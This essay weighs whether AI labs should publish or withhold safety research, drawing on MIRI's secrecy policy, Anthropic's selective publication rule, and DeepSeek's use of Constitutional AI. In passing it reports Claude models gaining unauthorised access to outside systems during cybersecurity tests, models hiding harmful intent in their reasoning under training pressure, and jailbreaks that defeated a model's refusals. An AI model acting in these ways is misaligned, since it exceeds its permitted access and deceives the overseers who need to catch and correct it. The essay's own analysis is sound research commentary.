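# Should AI labs publish or withhold their safety research?

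## What publishing a safety result can change

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which is work on making systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do much of this work. They also do capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks generally, or cheaper to train and run. A lab that finds a way to make models safer can publish it for anyone to use, or withhold it. The argument for withholding is that the same finding may help everyone build more powerful AI, including developers who take less care. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, made secrecy its default in 2018. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes safety work and withholds capabilities work.

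### Adoption, correction, spillover and misuse

If a lab finds a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users, the main benefit it can hope for from publishing is that other developers will use the method too. A catastrophe caused by a rival's model would hurt everybody, so a technique that only one lab uses removes only part of the danger. Whether a rival adopts it depends a good deal on how much money, speed or performance the rival would give up by using it, which is often called the alignment tax. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives the extreme case of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer in a close race could lose the lead by accepting that handicap, so it would have little reason to adopt the method.

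Even bitter competitors have shared safety technology when sharing did them little harm. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to a clear common interest and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give the similar example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. They expect that self-interest will also make some AI work worth sharing, such as standards for managing risk. The nuclear devices are an unusually easy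 case, though, because knowing how they work does not help anyone build a bigger bomb. A training method for AI models may be harder to separate from the rest of the technology.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and extend the work. Bostrom thinks safety research needs this more than capabilities research does, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system performs well and much less on whether it is safe. An optimistic team can fool itself about safety for longer. But when Navaie (2026) reviewed ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and it mostly covers checks made before publication, since a paper cannot cite a replication that came out after it. *NeurIPS Should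 Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a large machine learning conference, argues that researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but that more consequential safety claims about the most advanced models often come with less.

A lab has to weigh these benefits against capability spillover, which is any gain in general AI capability that a piece of safety research causes, intended or not. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They describe two ways spillover can happen. Safety and capability may be correlated, so that work on one improves the other. Or a safety advance may make a system more suitable for deployment, which matters commercially even if the underlying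 model is no more capable. They also worry that a finding that advances the whole field slightly may help a lagging rival much more. A careful lab wants differential progress, which improves safety more than it improves capabilities.

Some readers of a safety result will want to do harm, and defensive knowledge can help them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this property transferability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. One of their examples is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles in advance, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with the detector could filter articles the same way. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons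 pose a more direct problem because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, they involve information that governments consider sensitive.

### If others would find it anyway

Each of these effects is the difference between what happens if the lab publishes and what happens if it doesn't. If a rival would have made the same discovery three months later, publishing brings both adoption and spillover forward by only three months, and withholding the result achieves correspondingly little.

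Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that a reader would have acquired even without the publication. The reader might have discovered it independently, got it from others who wanted it, or learned it from another research group's publication. A publication therefore matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the finding but could not have made it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that fell just short of it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. A finished model helps those who cannot afford the computing power to train one.

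Independent discovery is common enough among leading labs to take seriously. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These were difficult results, though not safety techniques, and neither lab could have prevented others from reaching such findings by withholding its own. Earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to demonstrate that withholding was futile.

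Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing does less harm if attackers would discover the result independently. But they reject the argument that a lab may as well publish because some other researcher soon will, since every lab could say this of the others and then all of them would publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This method can give a different answer from predicting the effect of a single paper. A lab making that prediction has to count what its competitors are about to publish, while a lab that expects others to copy its policy has reason to consider what would happen if the whole field followed it.

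### Why openness protects less in AI than in software

Much of the case for openness in 2019 came from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the maker and then tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework to test whether that case also holds for AI research. In the framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to use it.

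Software does well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are much harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is closer to locks, because AI systems imitate people and attackers can therefore often exploit ordinary social habits. Shortly before they wrote, criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising a colleague by voice. Automatic detection helps less than it seems to, because attackers can train their systems to evade it and screening every call would mean surveillance, expense and false alarms.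 Also, the defenders are sometimes companies like Facebook, whose large AI research staffs could well have found the insight without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

That conclusion covers only deliberate misuse, and it fits research such as work on text generators better than research on safety techniques. An appendix extends the framework to careless users, where the remedy is to fix the technology itself. For the lab with the new training method, the published technique is that fix. It requires no change in social habits, only a decision by the developers of advanced models to use it. Since the defence already exists, the remaining difficulty is whether developers will pay for it.

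### Hazardous information and kinds of openness

Publishing a safety result can create an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can exist without such details. For example, a country is more likely to succeed in building an atomic bomb if it knows that one is possible. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which already published facts are especially dangerous. Secrecy also carries a risk, because an adversary can infer from a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea that the idea is valuable.

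In the 2017 paper, Bostrom asks which kinds of openness would be good for the world in the long run. He writes that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He thinks openness about capabilities, which means revealing what AI systems can do and how fast their makers expect progress, helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify a race. He is more concerned about publishing the results of capabilities research, which he classes as openness about science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race is closer and the leader has less room to pause. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the AI itself works. A leader far enough ahead can take the six months, but one with rivals close behind may lose its lead by doing so.

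*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model that suggests the opposite on this last point. In the model, labs slow down if they publish every capability finding immediately, because no lab can get ahead of the others and speed no longer wins the prize. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some research private, and findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A lab can then still get ahead, and Bostrom's worry about a close race returns. Bostrom approves of openness about safety only if spillover stays small, and neither argument addresses that condition.

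### Between publishing and withholding

A lab can also delay publication. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and in Axios' 2018 article *Computer science's public safety question*, several experts suggested waiting to publish a harmful result until a countermeasure is ready. A lab might delay publishing a safety technique for a different reason, such as to check for spillover first. Delay postpones adoption, and a delay with no end date is the same as withholding. Navaie proposes that a committee including outsiders approve each restriction, with a public record of the kind of material withheld and a date for reviewing the decision.

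Sharing a technique only with chosen groups keeps more of the benefit than withholding it. A lab can give the technique to other leading developers, or to vetted researchers who test and report on it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several gains from sharing between labs, including less duplicated work and a higher minimum standard of safety across the industry. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. However, a lab may be least willing to share with less careful developers, whose adoption would matter most.

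Finally, a lab can announce a result without its method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. Before publishing, they told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. By Bostrom's account, even this carries an idea hazard, since attackers now know there is something to find. Announcing the findings without the methods made sense because defenders could act on the warning alone, by switching to existing standards that do not share the weaknesses. But a safety technique is itself the remedy, so announcing one without its method gives a rival nothing to adopt, only the encouragement of knowing that it can be done.

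### A calculation with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the main effects trade off. Suppose a technique would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points if a rival lab adopted it, and publishing it gives a 30% chance of that. The expected gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. Suppose publishing also brings powerful AI half a month closer, and each month lost adds 0.4 points of risk. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, so the lab should publish. If the chance of adoption is only 5%, the expected gain falls to 0.1 points and the lab should not publish.

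| Chance of adoption | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Net effect of publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | risk falls by 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | no change |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | risk rises by 0.1 |

If there is a 50% chance that others would soon find the whole result, the expected gain and loss from publishing both halve, so the better choice stays the same. That choice can change if others would find only part of the result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that rivals would have found the speed-up anyway, because it makes money, but they would not have thought of the safety use. The expected loss then falls to 0.04 points, and publishing is the better choice even at a 5% chance of adoption.

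The sum omits outside correction and misuse, and it treats the 0.4 points per month as a constant. In Gan's model, whose inputs are also illustrative, the value of a month's delay depends on what safety researchers learn during it. If they learn nothing, delay makes matters worse, because the world spends longer exposed to dangerous systems. Labs in the model also respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. Taking 30% off the gain in the invented example would raise the break-even chance of adoption from 10% to about 14%. The sum also counts only risk. Bostrom points out that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want advanced AI sooner, because it might save lives. They would count part of that half month as a benefit.

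## The case for withholding, from MIRI's 2018 policy onward

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. For years its researchers worked mostly on theory and published much of it. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results to itself (MIRI, 2018). Nate Soares, its executive director, signed the announcement, though other staff wrote parts of it.

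### What MIRI decided to keep private

MIRI called its work "deconfusion", which Soares described as making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was the question of what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞. At ten he had no coherent answer, and neither did the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he had one, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He thought that "optimisation", and the idea of aiming an AI at a goal, were still about as muddled as infinity had been in 1700.

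One earlier result of this kind was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares didn't expect engineers to have a use for it, and they didn't, but he valued it because nobody could have written down such a method a few years earlier. The newer work, which MIRI began in 2017, was more ambitious. It included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly all modern AI systems. The alternative was supposed to be as broadly useful, but transparent enough to align from the start.

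MIRI made this work "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. This reversed the practice in most of science, where researchers share their results unless they have a reason not to.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

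Soares worried mainly that nobody can tell in advance which insights will help capabilities. He explained this with two analogies from mathematics.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. An ordinary square root program returns one number, which may be slightly off because of rounding. An interval program takes a lower and an upper bound, say 4 and 9, and returns the bounds 2 and 3, so the user knows how large the error could be. Developing this method takes careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster, and nobody could use it to speed up AI. If alignment insights are like this, Soares wrote, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible so that AI developers adopt them.

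Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and it still shapes how they think about their algorithms. Yet it can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If alignment insights are like this, it is much less clear that spreading them does any good.

The policy depends on a prediction about what MIRI would discover. Soares found it quite plausible that concepts clear enough to solve alignment would also make AI more capable, and he thought MIRI couldn't tell early on which of its results would do so. Waiting keeps the choice open, because publication can't be undone.

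Probability theory is an awkward example for supporters of delay, though. Mathematicians were studying it in the seventeenth century, and its inventors could not have contemplated a delay long enough to reveal its use in image classifiers. Everyone else would have gone without statistics in the meantime. Soares accepted that delays might have to be very long, and wrote of ideas that follow five or ten years after an insight. A delay is useful only if it lasts long enough to show what a result leads to and ends while the result can still help.

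He also said the worry would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AI as capable as people, because new basic theory would then have little time to influence capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if that time was short.

### Thinking in closed rooms

Some of MIRI's reasons would hold even if none of its results turned out to be dangerous. Many of its researchers, Soares included, noticed that they were avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. He feared that these included most of the deep insights they were looking for. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming for longer. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) opened an online discussion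 of the policy, in which David Manheim described a similar problem in biosecurity. People who work on preventing attacks avoid discussing them publicly in case they give someone the idea, and he found that keeping thought and conversation separate had a real drawback.

This evidence is self-reported, and quiet may explain some of the benefits researchers described. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural areas and lived together in small groups, and MIRI (2020) reported that they found surprisingly large benefits there too. MIRI's secrecy rule was in force both before and after the move.

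Soares thought outsiders would lose little in the meantime. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Writing up half-formed ideas for strangers takes time, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it did the work. But Maxwell said he found the equations by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept his notebooks private.

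Finally, MIRI expected to make better decisions later. It would know more about which findings to develop, and could choose between telling the public and telling only certain groups. Soares weighed this against two drawbacks of waiting: others would have less time to build on a result, and someone might waste effort rediscovering it.

### What secrecy cost

MIRI expected withholding to have "substantial" drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would get less criticism and fewer ideas from outside, researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have used, and donors would have less to judge it by. The effect on funding was manageable, at least at first. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. More than two thirds of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, so an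 organisation that depends on many small donors might not manage as well.

In the discussion that Bensinger opened, Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for building a field of alignment research, but he thought it made sense for MIRI, which had decided to concentrate on its own research for at least a few years. Others described what the field would lose. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not researchers yet and were probably reading MIRI's work to find out whether they could do it. A student planning a dissertation in the area, posting as TurnTrout, expected that duplicating what MIRI already knew would be frustrating.

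MIRI defended its policy by arguing that plenty of people were already doing outreach and few were working directly on the core problems. That division of labour is reasonable for one small institute, but it wouldn't work as a rule for everyone, because the newcomers MIRI hoped to hire had to learn the subject from somebody's published work.

MIRI allowed exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined after an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He believed alignment needed collaboration with the wider machine learning community, and he promised to review each result for possible harm before releasing it. In 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He has since become the alignment science lead at Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

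### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI continued to withhold most of its research.

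Soares didn't list secrecy among the three causes, but it could have contributed to two of them. An outside reader might have spotted a flaw in the theory or suggested a better way to carry out the project. If the subject was simply too hard, publishing wouldn't have saved the project. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because they haven't seen the work. The failure also doesn't show that secrecy prevented any harm. Secrecy could have done so only if MIRI had found something that other people could have used to build more powerful AI, and nobody outside knows whether it did. Other researchers can't learn from an attempt they have never seen, and some of them may repeat it.

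### From private results to a ban on research

By 2023 MIRI had concluded that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Changing public opinion requires publishing, and MIRI's updates from autumn 2026 are mostly policy memos and public appeals. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that countries build an "Off Switch" (the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI development) and later agree to halt work on the most advanced systems.

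MIRI's governance team turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban large training runs and restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Signatories would sort this research into monitored and prohibited work, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

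The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argues that limits on computing power would eventually become ineffective without such restrictions. On past trends, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. After five years of that trend, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²².

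MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it, unless officials decide it is safe to release. This is much like MIRI's 2018 default, but with the force of law. Whether it is compatible with free speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

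The draft is meant to restrict capabilities research, and MIRI wants the halt partly to give researchers time to work on safe designs. But a safety result that resembled probability theory would still pose the problem Soares described in 2018. Representatives of each signatory, working in a single division, would have to decide whether to restrict the result, and they could foresee what it would lead to no better than he could.

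### Trusted networks, or almost no publication at all

In 2023 Soares applied the case for secrecy to interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. He supported this research but thought that understanding AI systems better might also help people make them much more capable. He wanted findings that could significantly advance the frontier of AI capabilities to stay private, though researchers at different organisations could share them freely with one another if they had committed not to use them for that purpose.

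He didn't think the field should close immediately. He guessed that it wasn't yet near any such findings and that it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that if interpretability succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and that researchers would have to go private before then. He also thought it much more important to stop the open publication of plain capabilities research. His concern is more immediate than the one in 2018, because interpretability deals with the kind of system that companies already run, whereas MIRI's theory might have taken a decade to affect anyone's products.

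Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, went much further and argued that nearly all such work should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment, and Leake thinks alignment is also the harder problem, so a published idea is more likely to help capabilities work. Leake adds that careless people gain more from reading published ideas, because careful people can work out more for themselves. In the comments on the post, Leake allowed that research on what goals an AI should have is mostly good to publish, unlike research on how to give an AI any goal at all. Some researchers also worry that AI models trained on published safety research could learn how people plan to test and control them.

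One critic answered Leake by supposing that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and that all are equally able. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by at most a tenth, a smaller effect than if they stopped publishing and this halved the pace of safety research. Other critics added that capabilities researchers ignore most ideas until an experiment shows that they work, so an untested idea in a blog post rarely has much influence.

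The arithmetic depends on two assumptions, that safety researchers' findings add no more to capabilities than capabilities researchers' findings do, and that the safety research is worth something. Leake doubts that most of it helps alignment more than capabilities, and anyone who agrees will have little objection to slowing it down. Much of the disagreement about secrecy is therefore about how good the published work is.

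### Who is trusted, and who gets the technique

Soares's network would admit people who promise not to use what they learn to push the frontier. A strict reading of that promise would exclude the companies that build the most advanced models, because pushing the frontier is their business, yet they most need the findings. A looser reading would admit them, but their promise would be very hard to check because a company can use an insight in training without telling anyone. In 2018 MIRI said it might share its work with a project that was committed to the common good and took security seriously, and MIRI would have decided which projects qualified. One of Leake's critics complained that it is hard to say who counts as a trusted researcher without being self-serving. Leake admitted that no system for private sharing existed, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

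Even with a perfect system of trust, a safety technique would help only if someone used it. Soares accepted in 2018 that MIRI's findings would eventually need to "go out into the world" to be useful. MIRI doesn't build frontier models, so a technique that never left MIRI would protect nobody. A lab that builds them could at least use a withheld technique itself.

Such a lab could also offer the technique to its rivals in private. But a rival that has to give up speed or performance to use the technique will want to examine it first, and can then exploit whatever helps capabilities. The rival will also have less reason to believe the technique works, since few outsiders will have tested it. Private sharing could still do a lot of good if only two or three companies were near building dangerous systems and all of them were willing to listen.

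MIRI's draft treaty would avoid much of this difficulty by barring everyone, including rivals, from training dangerous models. Researchers would then have time to finish a safety technique before anyone needs it. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Without an agreement, a lab that withholds a safety technique still has to get it to other developers before they build the systems that need it.

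## The case for publishing, and Anthropic's selective rule

A safety technique that stays inside one lab protects only that lab's models. Publishing it makes it available to every developer at once, including those the lab has never heard of and those it wouldn't trust with a private briefing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this part of the company's strategy. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he hoped other companies would adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, so that its work would reduce the risk from everyone's models.

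Outsiders often can't do this research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that studying a large model's internal workings requires developing one in-house. Most universities and small developers can't afford to do that. If the few labs that can do the work keep their results private, everyone else may wait a long time for a substitute.

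How much publication achieves also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and Anthropic sketched three possibilities. If existing techniques are nearly good enough, one more published method adds little. If the problem is hard but solvable, Anthropic's main contribution would be to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. If the problem is practically unsolvable, the most useful result would be strong evidence of that, which could persuade the rest of the world to stop, but only if people outside the company see it. MIRI's argument for secrecy was about deep insights that might speed up AI, so it applies much less to publishing evidence that a safety method fails.

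Open work is also easier to check, and even preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in an argument. METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public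 version. A lab could get some of these benefits by sharing privately with one trusted reviewer, but then everyone else has to rely on that reviewer.

### From OpenAI's Charter to Anthropic's three types of research

OpenAI set out an early version of selective publication in its Charter in 2018, the year MIRI adopted its secrecy rule. OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also committed to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research, which is a bigger promise than publishing it, because a published paper can go unused.

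Anthropic's 2023 essay divided its own research into three types:

- **Capabilities** research makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Anthropic included work that makes language models more efficient or improves the algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops new ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Examples are RLHF and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their answers.
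- **Alignment science** tests whether those methods really work and whether they will keep working on stronger models. It includes interpretability and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish the first type, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It said its published safety work comes from the other two. The second type fits this rule awkwardly, because Anthropic acknowledged that these techniques are often economically valuable, and people in the field dispute whether RLHF was safety research at all.

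The rule is less mechanical than the three types suggest. In an online discussion of the essay, Anthropic's staff said they didn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish. They weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases. They declined to explain in detail what they regarded as safe because they thought doing so would be irresponsible.

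Anthropic was equally cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was a real commercial sacrifice for a young company, but it could last only until other companies caught up.

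### What Anthropic published and withheld in 2025 and 2026

Other developers could use some of Anthropic's recent publications directly. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and another grades the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, and let anyone reuse the text without asking permission.

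Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic followed in May with *Teaching Claude Why*, which explained what kinds of training had worked on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution helped too. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but didn't help in separate audits. That last result could help a rival lab avoid trusting a similar improvement in its own scores, and it's hard to see how it would help anyone build a more powerful model.

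Anthropic has also published assessments of its own risks. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR. One internal reviewer was Evan Hubinger, who had negotiated an exemption from MIRI's secrecy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered misalignment at much greater length, but the public version was redacted.

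The biggest known omissions concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential details that might help competitors move faster, nearly the same reason it gave in 2023 for withholding capabilities work.

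The 2023 rule still appears to stand. Anthropic still had it on its website in July 2026, and in November Amodei wrote that the company's theory of how to reduce risk was unchanged. But the company's reluctance to lead the field, which kept the first Claude private, has weakened. Amodei now argues that a company has more influence on others' practices if it leads, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic has also become more willing to reveal what unreleased models can do. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from tests of unreleased models. The companies run these tests partly to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. They withheld the methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Withholding the methods fits the rule because they are a capability.

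### What DeepSeek took from Constitutional AI

Andy Matuschak (2023), an independent software researcher, asked in notes on Anthropic's essay whether other labs would take any notice of the company's published safety work. He complained that Anthropic had not explained why or how they would.

The clearest answer so far comes from Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. They wanted to train a model to be harmless without paying people to label thousands of harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles and trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers and chose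 the one that better fitted a principle, and those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still rated answers for helpfulness, but AI judgments replaced theirs on harmlessness.

Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek used the approach to train its V3 model, and credited Anthropic's paper in its December 2024 technical report. DeepSeek used it for a different problem, which was getting feedback on open-ended tasks such as essays. No simple rule can grade these, whereas a program can check a mathematics answer or run code. DeepSeek used V3 itself to judge answers, combined several of its judgments by voting, and used the result as feedback. It reported that this significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations.

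So a rival in another country read the work and used it, with no agreement between the companies, but it took the part that made its product better. DeepSeek needed a cheap source of feedback, and Constitutional AI supplied one that works for quality as well as harmlessness. By the definitions in this debate, this was both adoption and capability spillover.

It also didn't make DeepSeek's later models hard to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported tests of R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from that May. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that showing alignment work to be commercially useful would encourage developers to invest more in safety generally. DeepSeek's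 case is much stronger evidence that alignment work is commercially useful than that this leads developers to invest more in safety.

### Techniques with a safety cost

Constitutional AI was easy to adopt because it saved money. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, are a harder test of whether other labs will adopt published safety research. These are separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. A rival that adds them pays all of that extra cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know that a filter stopped an attack.

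Some companies do accept the expense of running a filter. In July 2025 OpenAI put a two-stage filter on its ChatGPT agent to catch dangerous questions about biology, after deciding to treat the system as highly capable in that area. The design broadly resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI had its own safety framework and reasons, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's paper led to it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a design that costs much less to run, but no reduction in cost would solve DeepSeek's problem, which is that anyone can download its models and run them without the filter.

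Companies don't always use the safety tools they have. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a highly accurate method for watermarking ChatGPT's text. The method would have made it easier to catch students who passed the text off as their own, but OpenAI had held it back for about two years. In a company survey, nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival product didn't. OpenAI's other worries included the effect on people who write in a second language. OpenAI already knew how to watermark text, so a paper from another lab explaining how to do it would have changed nothing.

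A lab that takes safety seriously can also fail to follow published advice. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers published evidence that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those intentions while still misbehaving. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on that reasoning, since it is one of the few places where people can catch a model planning something harmful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the matters Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic's staff almost certainly knew about the earlier warning. Publishing such advice doesn't ensure the constant care needed to follow it across a huge training operation.

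Amodei thinks reputation can make up for some of the missing incentive. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an executive with an interest in this conclusion, and he doesn't name the practices. His claim is still plausible for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing risk reports, but less so for a detail of training that slows a model down, because few recruits would know whether a company had adopted it.

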